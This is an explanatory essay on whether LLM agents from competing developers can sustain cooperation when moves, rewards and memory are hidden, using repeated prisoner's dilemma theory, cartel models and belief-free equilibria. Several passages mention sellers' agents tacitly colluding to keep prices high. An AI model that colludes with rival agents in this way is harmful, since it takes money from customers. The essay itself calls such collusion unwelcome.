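# Cooperation among AI agents from rival developers when actions are hidden

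## What is the problem, and why does it matter who built the agents?

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts on behalf of a user or a company, for example by sending messages, placing orders, or accepting or refusing a price. When the agents of two competing companies deal with each other, both companies often do better if both agents cooperate, but each does better still if only its own agent cheats. Game theorists have studied this conflict since 1950. Their classic remedy is reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and retaliating against those who do not. But reciprocity requires some evidence of what the other agent did, and agents from rival developers often have little such evidence.

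Agents from rival developers already interact. In April 2025 Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other, hand over tasks and return results. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), more than 150 organisations support it, and companies use it in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. The Agentic AI Foundation, the standard's new host, says in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) that these backers include direct competitors. It also describes shopping agents and merchants' agents that use A2A to deal with each other, from finding a product to pricing and delivery. Both foundations promote the standard, and neither reports how often competitors' agents do business with each other.

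### One round

Suppose two companies each run an agent that processes invoices over the same payment network. Every day each agent runs into an error in the network, such as a malformed invoice that triggers a double payment, and can report it to the other company's agent. Sharing a report lowers the sender's payoff by 1, because a report takes work and reveals something about the sender's own systems, and raises the receiver's payoff by 2. If neither agent shares, each company's payoff for the day is 1. An agent *cooperates* when it accepts a loss to give its partner a larger gain, here by sharing its report, and *defects* when it withholds the report.

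| Payoff to the agent's company | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 2 | 0 |
| Agent withholds | 3 | 1 |

If the partner shares, withholding brings 3 and sharing brings 2. If the partner withholds, withholding brings 1 and sharing brings 0. Withholding is better by 1 either way. The other agent faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and each company gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both agents had shared.

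This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits its discovery, with some caveats, to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess. Mutual defection is the game's only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to hold, so an agent that knows nothing about its partner's rewards has the same reason to withhold.

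Taking turns does not help. If one company's agent has to send its report first, the other can take the report and send nothing back. The first agent foresees this, so it sends nothing either. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests.

### Many rounds, and the trouble with a last one

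But the two agents meet every day, so an agent that gets no report today can withhold its own tomorrow. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game every round and can base each move on what they have observed so far.

Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose the companies have signed a contract for exactly 20 days. Nothing follows day 20, so both agents withhold on that day, whatever happened earlier. On day 19 both agents know how day 20 will go, so sharing cannot earn any later reward and they withhold then too. The same reasoning applies to day 18 and every day before it, so the agents never share. The argument also holds if the contract sets only an upper limit on the number of rounds, provided both agents know the limit and know that the other knows it.

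In practice, though, people treat long games of fixed length much as they treat games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One explanation is that players are unsure what kind of partner they have. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some chance that the partner is a simple reciprocator, there are equilibria in which two rational players cooperate until shortly before the end. There is plenty of room for such doubt about an agent from another company, so a fixed end date probably harms cooperation less in practice than in theory. However, the same assumptions also allow equilibria with very little cooperation.

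Most of the theory assumes that no round is known in advance to be the last. After each round, another follows with *continuation probability* δ. With δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. δ can also stand for the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's, and the calculations are the same.

### How much future a threat needs

A *reciprocal strategy* makes an agent's cooperation depend on the cooperation it has observed in its partner. The harshest common version, *grim trigger*, cooperates until the first observed defection and then defects forever. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the partner's last observed move. *Generous tit-for-tat* does the same, but after an observed defection it still cooperates with a fixed probability.

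Suppose for now that both agents see every move, and that the partner plays grim trigger. An agent that shares every day earns 2 a day. Counting each later day at its probability of happening, that stream is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that withholds today gets 3 once. From tomorrow on the partner withholds, the agent's best answer is to withhold as well, and it earns 1 a day:

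3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Sharing is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and so

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the gap between the best payoff and the punishment payoff. With δ = 0.9, honest sharing is worth 20 and cheating is worth 12. With δ = 0.3, honest sharing is worth about 2.9 and cheating about 3.4, so the threat of punishment does not deter cheating.

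Tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s, has the same threshold in this game. Withholding one report saves the agent 1 today. The partner withholds in return tomorrow, so the agent loses 2, which is worth 2δ today. The agent gains nothing by cheating as long as 2δ is at least 1.

Forgiveness makes defection harder to deter. If the partner forgives with probability g, the expected loss shrinks to 2δ(1 − g), and the threat works only when δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − g)). An agent that forgives a quarter of all defections needs δ to be at least 2/3. An agent that forgives half of them can deter only a partner who values future payoffs as much as present ones. Molander's 1985 formula for the highest forgiveness rate that stingier strategies cannot exploit gives the same limit of one half for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When moves are visible and nobody makes mistakes, forgiveness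 has no benefit, because every defection is deliberate.

An agent must also be willing to carry out its threat. Under grim trigger it would be, because once both agents withhold for ever, neither gains by sharing alone. Under tit-for-tat it may not be. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, the two then take turns defecting, and the injured agent earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. At δ = 0.9 that stream is worth about 15.8, compared with 20 if the injured agent had ignored the defection.

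### What patience can and cannot guarantee

Full cooperation under grim trigger is one of many equilibria. A *folk theorem* is a result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome in equilibrium. In the error-report game, "mutually beneficial" means that each company averages more than 1 a day, because it can secure 1 by withholding, whatever its partner does. The proof generalises grim trigger. The companies follow a pattern of sharing that gives such an outcome, and any departure from it brings permanent withholding. When δ is close enough to 1, the lasting loss outweighs any gain from a single day's cheating.

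The pattern need not be fair. The agents could both share on alternate days, giving each company an average of 1.5. Or one agent could share every day while the other shares on three days out of four, giving the first company an average of 1.5 and the second 2.25. Both companies still do better than under mutual withholding, so the threat of returning to mutual withholding can keep both agents following the pattern.

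Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because an agent loses 1 a day by sharing with a partner that never will. The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee that any two agents will reach it. When developers design their agents separately, the agents can easily fail to cooperate. For example, if one developer's agent plays grim trigger and the other's withholds on the first day to see what happens, planning to share from then on, the first agent will punish the second forever.

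These calculations don't depend on who else gains or loses. The same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, with the same threshold of 1/2, can describe two sellers' agents that cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting. Companies that swap error reports make a payment network safer for everyone who uses it, whereas a cartel takes money from its customers. Anything that makes reciprocity harder for rival agents is therefore unwelcome when they would share error reports, but welcome when they would fix prices.

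### Moves, rewards and memory

The threshold of 1/2 depends on generous assumptions about what the agents know about each other. An agent may not know another's moves, rewards or memory, and each of these gaps causes different problems.

A *hidden action* is a move that the partner does not observe directly and must infer from evidence. If errors turn up on most days instead of every day, a missing report is ambiguous. The partner's agent may have met no error, met one and kept quiet, or sent a report that a spam filter blocked. A report that does arrive may still lack the detail that mattered. An agent makes a *misreading* when it takes a cooperative move for a defection, or the reverse. Under grim trigger, a single misreading of an honest partner is enough to end cooperation for good.

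An agent's rewards can be hidden even when every move is visible. They depend partly on the instructions it serves, which may be quite different from what its partner assumes. Suppose the other company's reports reveal more than they appear to, so that sharing lowers its payoff by c instead of 1. Under grim trigger, its agent will then share only if δ is at least c/2. If c is 1.8, δ must be at least 0.9. If c is above 2, mutual sharing is worse for that company than mutual withholding, so no threat of withholding will make its agent share. From the missing reports alone, the partner can't tell whether the other company is greedy, impatient or facing different payoffs.

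An agent may also lack the memory it needs to retaliate. To play tit-for-tat, it has to remember one move, and to play grim trigger, it has to remember only whether its partner ever defected. Another company's agent may not remember even that, because its operator clears the record between sessions or has replaced the model. An agent with no record of yesterday cannot retaliate for yesterday's missing report, so a partner that knew about the gap could withhold reports without risk. The partner usually does not know, so it has to guess whether the other agent remembers and whether that agent believes that others do.

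### What the line between developers hides

If one company ran both invoice agents, it could settle most of this by looking things up. It could read each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the agent receives before any conversation starts. It could search the logs to see whether an error really occurred on Tuesday. It could read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, though that may not be reliable evidence. If the company had also developed the model, it could test or retrain the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds.

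Between rivals, all four are normally unavailable, for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets and security. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a design principle, which it calls "opaque execution". An agent sees only the abilities its partner advertises and the messages and results its partner sends. The partner's reasoning, plans, memory and the workings of its tools can all stay private. An agent can ask for the recent messages in a task. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, it can also check a cryptographic signature on its partner's "agent card", the published description of who the agent is and what it can do. The signature helps because an agent cannot reciprocate with a partner it does not recognise. But a verified name and a full set of messages do not show whether the partner found an error and did not report it.

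Game theorists have also studied the opposite extreme, in which players can read each other completely. Peter Danielson wrote programs that read and run one another's code before choosing a move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect, even in a single-round game, where there is no later round in which to retaliate. Some pairs of these programs never move, because each waits for the other in an endless loop.

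Copies of one language model have a weaker version of this advantage. They cannot read each other's code in any useful sense, but two copies with the same instructions will tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If they were certain to match, the only possible outcomes would be 2 each or 1 each. Ruby (2020), in a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the view that agents with certain decision theories can cooperate even in a one-shot game, because each treats its choice as determining what the shared procedure does on both sides. For an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's, sharing is the better choice once the chance of a match exceeds three quarters. This reasoning is contested, because on the orthodox view one copy's choice does not cause the other's, and withholding is still better by 1 whatever the partner does.

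Models from rival developers offer no such shortcut. They are trained differently and behave differently in games of this sort, and neither side can see how similar they are. Two competing companies that rent the same model from one developer are an intermediate case. Their agents have the same weights, but each company writes its own system prompt and keeps its own logs. A single line about protecting confidential information in one company's prompt could be enough to stop the reports.

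## Can retaliation work when everyone sees the same imperfect evidence?

Suppose the two invoice agents now send each other a report every day, but neither can tell whether the partner's report includes the detail that matters. Their only evidence is a notice that the payment network posts each evening, green if few payments failed and red if many did. Withheld details make a red notice more likely, but so does a busy day at the banks. The notice is a *public signal*, meaning that all players see the same imperfect evidence about past moves.

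Since both agents read the same notice, they can agree on when a punishment starts and ends. Agents with only private evidence could not count on that. But even with a shared notice, the agents cannot tell from a red one whether anyone cheated.

### Price wars without a culprit

Economists first studied this problem in cartels. George Stigler argued in 1964 that when no new firm can enter a market, the main obstacle to collusion is secret price cutting. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a similar idea as a repeated game. Several firms sell an identical product. Each chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, but not its rivals' output or the state of demand. If all the firms hold output down, they share something close to a monopoly's profit, but each could earn more by secretly producing extra. A low price may mean that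 a rival did this or that demand was weak.

The firms agree in advance on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price drops below it, all firms switch for a fixed time to the larger outputs they would choose without a cartel, which lowers everyone's profits. They then return to restricted output, whatever happened to prices in the meantime. Extra output raises a firm's profit today but increases the risk of a price war, and in equilibrium the two effects balance.

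In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that its rivals do best by complying, so it knows that a low price means only that demand was weak, yet the firms still start a price war. Green and Porter explain that if firms ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk, and restricting output would no longer be any firm's best choice. The threat therefore works only if the firms sometimes fight price wars when no one has cheated. Once a war has begun, each firm is willing to take part because it would lose by restricting its output alone.

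The firms would still gain collectively by calling off the war, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't rule that out. This matters for LLM agents because they can message each other and propose an amnesty after any red notice. If they always accept, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter cheating.

Green and Porter thought that their model fitted American rail freight in the 1880s well. In their numerical example, the weekly price has a 2.5% chance of setting off a price war and each war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the railroads. In the model, recurring price wars hold the cartel together, although many observers took such wars as a sign that a cartel was falling apart and that regulators need not step in. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz,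 2007) points out that the railroad cartel also collected data on each member's market share, which the firms in the model never see, so the historical fit is less close than the figures suggest.

### What false alarms cost

The invoice game shows how much honest agents lose to such punishments. The notice turns red with probability p if both agents share and q if one withholds. After a red notice, both agents may withhold for a while. Let L be the present value of the payoff each agent expects to lose after a red notice.

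An agent that withholds today gains 1 and raises the chance of a red notice from p to q. Sharing is at least as good when

(q − p)L ≥ 1, and so L ≥ 1/(q − p).

Any harsher punishment wastes payoff, so the best choice is L = 1/(q − p). But red notices also appear when both agents are honest. Each day of sharing brings an agent 2 and costs it pL in expected punishment, so its average payoff per day is

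v = 2 − p/(q − p).

This is the most that patient agents can get from symmetric punishment, in which both always behave alike. The analysis follows *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991), which studied symmetric equilibria of a prisoner's dilemma with noisy public evidence.

If p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the punished agent must lose 2.5, honest agents lose 0.25 a day to false alarms, and v is 1.75. The agents also need enough future cooperation to lose. Under the harshest available punishment, permanent withholding, each agent loses 0.75 a day from tomorrow on, or 0.75δ/(1 − δ) in present value. This loss is at least 2.5 when δ is about 0.77 or more.

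| Chance of red if both share (p) | Chance of red if one withholds (q) | Loss needed to deter (L) | Best average payoff (v) | Patience needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | no δ is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | no loss is enough | 1 | no δ is enough |

The top row shows the game with visible moves. When q is 0.2, a red notice is still twice as likely after a defection, but false alarms reduce honest agents' payoffs by 1 a day, their entire gain from cooperating. When q equals p, defecting doesn't change the chance of a red notice, so no punishment can deter it. In this game, agents gain from cooperating only if q is more than twice p.

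Greater patience does not raise v above 1.75 in the second row, because δ does not appear in the formula. When moves are visible, patient players can reach 2.

Too harsh a punishment also lowers the average payoff. At δ = 0.9, a pair that withholds forever after the first red notice averages only about 1.53. Withholding for five days and then resuming cooperation is enough to deter cheating and averages about 1.73. The agents could reach exactly 1.75 by using a shared random draw to withhold permanently after 37% of red notices.

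Delaying the evidence can also help. Suppose the network posts its notices two days at a time, and the agents punish only if both are red. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, withholding on one day raises the chance of two red notices from 0.01 to 0.02. The punishment must therefore be a loss of 100, but honest agents suffer it only once in a hundred two-day periods. False alarms then reduce their payoff by about 0.5 a day instead of 1, and v rises from 1 to about 1.5. The agents have to be very patient, with δ around 0.995, because otherwise they don't have 100 to lose.

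This works only if the agents can't see the first day's notice early. If they saw it was green, they would know no punishment could follow, and both would withhold on the second day. Pearce and colleagues separated three changes that have the same effect when players see every move: a lower interest rate, a shorter time between moves, and a shorter delay before evidence arrives. With noisy evidence their effects differ, and moving more often can make cooperation harder.

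### Evidence that points to one side

Symmetric punishment is wasteful because nobody gains what the punished agents lose. If the evidence points to one company, the punishment can instead transfer value from that company to the other.

Suppose the network replaces its single notice with a separate flag for each company. An honest company gets a flag with probability 0.1, and a company whose agent withholds gets one with probability 0.5. A flagged company pays the other 2.5. Withholding gains 1 but adds 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 to the expected payment, so it brings no net gain. When both companies are honest, each pays and receives an average of 0.25 a day, so each keeps the full 2. The evidence is as unreliable as before, but false alarms no longer reduce either company's average payoff.

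The companies can also compensate each other with reports instead of money. A flagged company's agent keeps sharing while its partner withholds for an agreed time. Each day of this, the flagged company loses 2 and its partner gains 1, so half of the loss goes to the partner. The companies lose even less if they let flags on one side cancel flags on the other and settle only when the balance grows large.

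Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved a general version of the folk theorem that holds, under certain conditions, when players see only noisy public evidence. The central condition is that a deviation by one player never produces the same pattern of evidence as a deviation by another. Small shifts of future payoff from one player to another can then deter deviations. Songzi Du found a mistake in the published proof of a lemma behind this step, and Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's *Erratum* gives a correct proof.

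A single red or green notice does not meet the condition, because it turns red equally often whichever agent withholds. If a red notice obliged company A to pay company B, B's agent could withhold to make a red notice more likely and collect the money. The notice would still fail if the two agents' defections had different effects. Suppose A's withholding turned the notice red half the time and B's 40% of the time. A's agent could withhold on three days out of four, at random, and produce red notices at B's rate. Distinguishing two such agents requires public evidence with at least three possible values. In 1986, Radner, Myerson and Maskin found a related limit in a partnership where the partners see only success or failure. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that even very patient partners in that setting fall short of full cooperation.

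Sannikov and Skrzypacz also describe a cartel that ran into this problem. Producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to collude by setting a target price and watching the market price. Prices stayed low, and the European producers blamed the American company ADM. An ADM executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was overproducing, but the others could not tell from the price alone. The producers then had their trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that had sold more than its allotment had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The cartel then had evidence about each member and a way to shift money between them.

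### Does speed help?

A fast partner can punish sooner, which leaves less time to profit from cheating. When moves are visible, speed therefore helps cooperation. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that with noisy evidence it can make cooperation impossible. In their model, two firms choose output and see only a noisy price, as in Green and Porter's, but they can change output at very short intervals. As the interval shrinks towards zero, the highest profit the firms can reach in equilibrium falls to what they would earn without colluding. The proof rests on three conditions:

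- evidence arrives as a continuous noisy stream, without sudden events;
- the firms can react to it quickly;
- it depends only on the firms' total output, so it does not show who produced what.

The cause is again false alarms. Suppose a firm's extra output lowers the day's average price by one standard deviation of its random variation. Over a single minute, the drop is only about 1/38 of the standard deviation for one-minute averages. Cheating for a minute earns little, so a small rise in the risk of a price war is enough to deter it. But to create that rise, the firms have to react to price dips that are almost as common when nobody cheats. As the periods get shorter, the ratio p/(q − p) grows without limit, and false alarms eliminate the firms' entire gain from colluding.

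The firms can't solve this problem by agreeing to judge each other only on the day's average price. A firm that sees high prices in the morning knows that a price war has become unlikely, so it produces more in the afternoon. Its rival expects this and produces more from the start. Side payments fail too, because the price doesn't show which firm overproduced, so a payment that deters one firm from overproducing encourages the other to do it.

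Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested this prediction on 96 people at Tilburg University, who played a market game in pairs. Each chose a low or a high output and saw only a noisy price. Depending on the group, participants could change output every period, every two periods or every three. The experimenters chose the payoffs so that collusion was an equilibrium only in the two-period group.

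Over the whole experiment the groups barely differed, with participants choosing the low, cooperative output 25% of the time with one-period intervals, 25% with two and 21% with three. Each participant played seven games, always with a new partner. The fastest group cooperated most in the early games, but the share of its members who cooperated in the opening period fell by about five percentage points per game. That share fell almost as quickly in the slowest group and hardly at all in the two-period group. By the last two games the two-period group cooperated most, as the theory predicts, but its lead over the fastest group was not statistically significant. These results support the theory only weakly, but they are clearer evidence that the usual advantage of speed disappears. In Friedman and Oprea's earlier experiment, where moves were visible, the median cooperation rate reached 90%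 when people could react almost instantly.

LLM agents can react far faster than people, but the impossibility result also requires the other two conditions. Agents that sell the same product and watch a common market price may come close to meeting all three. The invoice agents probably don't, because a failed payment is a sudden event. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, evidence also arrives as sudden events in Pearce and colleagues' model, where the effect of fast play depends on what the events mean. If the events are more frequent after a defection (bad news), some cooperation survives however fast the players act. If they are more frequent after cooperation (good news), fast play makes cooperation impossible. On this reasoning, fast agents would cooperate more easily on a network that announces failures than on one that announces successes.

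Companies can also slow their agents down, for example by letting them change policy only once a day or by having the network post its notices in batches. Each company would need assurance that its rival's agent was keeping to the slower schedule. Sellers' agents that stay fast and see only a noisy market price may still keep prices high. This is because the theorem applies to firms that play an equilibrium, and algorithms that learn to set prices by trial and error may not play one.

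### When one provider instructs many agents

Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, treat the AI providers as the players, whereas so far each agent has been a separate player. Each provider instructs a large population of clients, who play one another in many games at once. Shaki and colleagues compare this to online advertising, where one platform may bid for several advertisers in the same auction. A client knows its own provider but not its opponent's. A provider sees the moves in its clients' games but not which provider instructs the opponent. Each provider tries to maximise its clients' total payoff, and the clients follow its instructions.

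In a single round, this changes the outcome only if some provider can have clients on more than one side of the same game. Suppose one provider instructs 90% of the companies in the invoice game and a rival instructs the other 10%, with partners matched at random. If the large provider tells all its clients to share, each pays 1 and has a 90% chance of receiving 2 from a fellow client. Each client therefore gains 0.8 on average, so the large provider does best by telling them to share. The small provider's clients would each pay 1 for a 10% chance of 2, so it tells them to withhold. The large provider's clients then average 1.8 and the small provider's 2.8. Shaki and colleagues, using their own payoffs, also find that the large provider cooperates and its clients do worse. With the invoice payoffs, a provider shares in a single round only if it instructs more than half of the companies.

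When the game repeats, smaller providers can cooperate too. The evidence they share is clearer than a noisy price. Chance averages out in a very large population, so every provider sees almost exactly what share of companies withheld. If 1% too many withheld, everyone knows that some provider broke the agreement, but not which one.

The providers in Shaki and colleagues' proof take turns under inspection to find out who is cheating. The inspected provider sometimes deliberately departs from the agreed pattern, at random moments that only it knows in advance. Everyone knows how many clients it has and can calculate the largest departure it could cause alone. If a different provider is cheating often enough to profit, some of its cheating will very probably coincide with one of these tests. The combined departure is then too large for the inspected provider to have caused alone, so the others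 clear that provider and inspect the next one. If the inspected provider is the one cheating, departures happen more often than the agreed rate of tests, and the others punish it for a fixed time. A provider that cheats rarely enough to stay within the allowed rate gains very little.

Shaki and colleagues use this scheme to prove a folk theorem for providers. Sufficiently patient providers can come as close as they like to any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could impose on it. The result is slightly weaker than an equilibrium, because a provider might still gain a tiny amount by deviating. Innocent providers still suffer occasionally, because their random tests can exceed the allowed rate by chance, but longer inspections make this rarer.

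The proof assumes that all providers know each other's client shares, or at least how likely different shares are. It also assumes that clients always obey and never switch provider. Shaki and colleagues present their work as forward-looking theory and make no claim about current systems. Rival developers would have to agree on the order of inspections, the rate of tests and the length of punishments, and the theorem does not cover how they would do so. The method also does not carry over to a single pair of invoice agents, whose evening notice can turn red when neither has withheld anything.

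## Can it work when each agent has only its own evidence?

Now suppose the payment network posts no evening notice. Each invoice agent still gets a daily report from the other, but it has to judge for itself whether the report includes the detail that matters. With probability ε = 0.05, it mistakes a full report for an empty one, or an empty one for a full one. Each judgment is a *private signal*, meaning evidence about past moves that is imperfect and seen by only one player. Neither agent knows how the other read its last report, and we assume at first that one agent's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.

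When agents have only private signals, one can start a punishment that its partner takes for an unprovoked attack. A shared notice avoided this problem because both agents knew when a punishment had started, even though it might be undeserved.

### One misreading, many retaliations

Two tit-for-tat agents, A and B, both share on day 1, but A misreads B's report as empty. If they make no further mistakes, the next days go as follows.

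| Day | Agent A | Agent B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shares | shares | both start by cooperating |
| 2 | withholds | shares | A retaliates for the report it misread |
| 3 | shares | withholds | B retaliates for day 2, while A copies B's sharing |
| 4 | withholds | shares | A retaliates for day 3 |

The agents keep taking turns withholding until one of them misreads another report. If the agent about to retaliate mistakes the empty report for a full one, both share again. If the other agent mistakes a full report for an empty one, both withhold until one of them misreads a report again.

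To find the long-run result, let an agent share with probability p after a report it reads as full, and with probability q after one it reads as empty. Because some readings are wrong, its response to what the partner really did is weaker than its rule suggests. It shares with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + εq after the partner shared, and

q′ = εp + (1 − ε)q after the partner withheld.

If both agents use the same rule and each shares on a fraction x of days in the long run, then x = p′x + q′(1 − x), and so

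x = q′/(1 − p′ + q′).

For tit-for-tat, p is 1 and q is 0. With ε = 0.05, p′ is 0.95, q′ is 0.05 and x is 50%. The agents do no better than if each tossed a coin every day, and each company averages 1.5.

Better evidence delays the decline but doesn't change this long-run figure, because for tit-for-tat both q′ and 1 − p′ equal ε, which cancels out. With ε = 0.05, the first misreading comes after about ten days on average, and the chance that an agent shares is down to 74% on day 8. With ε = 0.001, the first misreading comes after about 500 days on average.

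Generous tit-for-tat recovers much better. If both agents forgive half of the empty reports they see, p′ is 0.975 and q′ is 0.525, so in the long run they cooperate on about 95% of days. If they forgive only one in ten, they still cooperate on 76% of days.

But an agent that forgives half of all defections is easy to exploit. By withholding a report, its partner gains 1 today and lowers its own chance of receiving a report tomorrow from 0.975 to 0.525. With δ = 0.9, the partner's expected loss is 2 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.81, which is less than the 1 it gains, so it does better to withhold every day. The pair therefore reaches 95% only as long as neither company looks for a more profitable rule.

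### Why punish an honest partner?

Harsher strategies have a different problem. Suppose both agents play grim trigger and each knows the other does. On day 1, A reads B's report as empty. But a grim-trigger agent always shares on day 1, so A knows it misread the report. There is a 95% chance that B read A's report correctly and will share again on day 2.

If A now withholds forever, as grim trigger requires, its future payoffs are worth about 12.0 at δ = 0.9. If it ignores the reading and carries on as before, they are worth about 15.2. So A should ignore it. B can work this out too, so the threat of punishment no longer deters it. B can send an empty report on day 1 without risk, because A will attribute the reading to error.

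Green and Porter's firms also punish when they know that nobody cheated, but they all see the same low price and start the price war together. Agent A would punish alone, because B doesn't know about the bad reading and is probably still cooperating.

Hitoshi Matsushima proved a more general version of this argument in 1991. As Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, summarises it, permanent defection is the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma under three conditions:

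- the players' signals are independent of each other, once their moves are given;
- the players don't randomise;
- their behaviour doesn't depend on parts of their private history that have no bearing on payoffs.

One solution is to give the agents a real reason for doubt. Suppose that before day 1 each agent chooses its strategy at random, playing grim trigger with probability 80% and withholding every day with probability 20%. If A reads the first report as empty, the chance that B always withholds rises from 20% to 83%, so A does better to withhold too. Bhaskar and Obara used this kind of initial randomisation in 2002 to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with very accurate private signals. In their equilibrium, the players divide the rounds into several interleaved games and randomise again at the start of each one.

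However, an agent that relies on such reasoning must keep estimating what its partner has seen. *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2008) explains that these estimates quickly become complicated, even when the strategies are simple. B's next move depends on how B interpreted A's reports, but A never learns that interpretation, and every new day adds more possible histories.

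### Keeping the partner indifferent

Ely and Välimäki (2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid these estimates. In their equilibrium, each player randomises so that its partner earns the same from cooperating as from defecting, whatever either has seen. An agent therefore loses nothing by retaliating, even if it is sure that its partner was honest.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) named this kind of equilibrium in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. An equilibrium is *belief-free* if each player's strategy would still be a best reply even if the player secretly learned everything its partner had observed. A player therefore doesn't need to form beliefs about its partner's history.

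The invoice game needs only a simple version. Sharing a report today costs an agent 1. It raises the chance that the partner reads a full report from ε to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε. A full reading makes the partner more likely to share tomorrow by p − q. Tomorrow's report is worth 2, or 2δ today. There are no later effects, because the partner's rule looks back only one day. Sharing and withholding are therefore equally good when

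2δ(1 − 2ε)(p − q) = 1, and so p − q = 1/(2δ(1 − 2ε)).

With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the gap between p and q must be 1/1.62, or 0.617. An agent that always shares after a full reading must then share after 38.3% of empty ones. This strategy is a form of generous tit-for-tat, and two agents that use it cooperate on about 93% of days in the long run.

Against such a partner, an agent that shares every day averages 1.94 a day, with each day weighted by its chance of happening. An agent that never shares gets 3 on the first day and less afterwards, and it also averages 1.94. An agent that follows the 38.3% rule does too, so two agents that both use the rule are in equilibrium.

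The average payoff of 1.94 is 2 − ε/(1 − 2ε). It equals the best payoff under symmetric punishment with a shared notice that catches 95% of defections and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Greater patience doesn't raise the payoff in either case.

The next table shows how the rule changes with the quality of the evidence. The middle columns assume δ = 0.9.

| Chance of misreading (ε) | Forgiveness that keeps the partner indifferent | Long-run cooperation | Patience needed (δ) |
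|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 99% | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 38% | 93% | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 31% | 84% | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 7% | 58% | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | none possible | – | no δ below 1 is enough |

In a belief-free equilibrium, agents with worse evidence have to forgive less, even though they start more feuds by mistake. They notice fewer defections, so they have to punish each one they notice more heavily. People seem to do the opposite. Heller cites a 2013 laboratory experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, in which participants retaliated more severely when their evidence was more accurate. The equilibrium therefore describes people's behavior poorly, though a company could still program an agent to follow it.

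Programming the agent would not be hard, since Ely and Välimäki show that simple machines with a finite number of internal states and a source of randomness can carry out their strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, such strategies are enough for a folk theorem if players are patient and their private signals are accurate enough. Ely and colleagues found that in most other games, belief-free equilibria reach only some of the outcomes that a folk theorem would cover, even when the noise almost disappears. Agents with more complicated choices than sharing or withholding may therefore need different strategies.

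### How exact the numbers have to be

The rule works only if p − q has exactly the right value, and that value depends on the partner's patience. Suppose A's developer believes that B's δ is 0.95 and sets p − q to 0.585. If B's δ is really 0.9, B gives up 1 by sharing and gets back only 0.95, so it should always withhold. If the developer instead guesses 0.85, it sets p − q to 0.654. B then gets back 1.06 and should share every day and never retaliate, so A could start withholding without being punished.

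*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies equilibria that don't depend on such a guess, because the same strategies must remain an equilibrium for every δ above some level. Many cooperative outcomes meet this requirement when players see every move. But the paper proves that when signals are private and independent, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, the requirement forces players to play the one-shot equilibrium in every round, so the invoice agents would never share.

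Another weakness of indifference, Kandori notes, is that players have only a weak incentive to follow a belief-free equilibrium, since they lose nothing by choosing differently. In 2000 V. Bhaskar argued that such equilibria may not survive small, private variations in payoffs. For example, an invoice agent might find reports slightly easier to write on some days than on others. If sharing and withholding are otherwise equally good, the agent will share on the easier days and withhold on the rest, whatever its partner did the day before, so its partner has no reason to cooperate.

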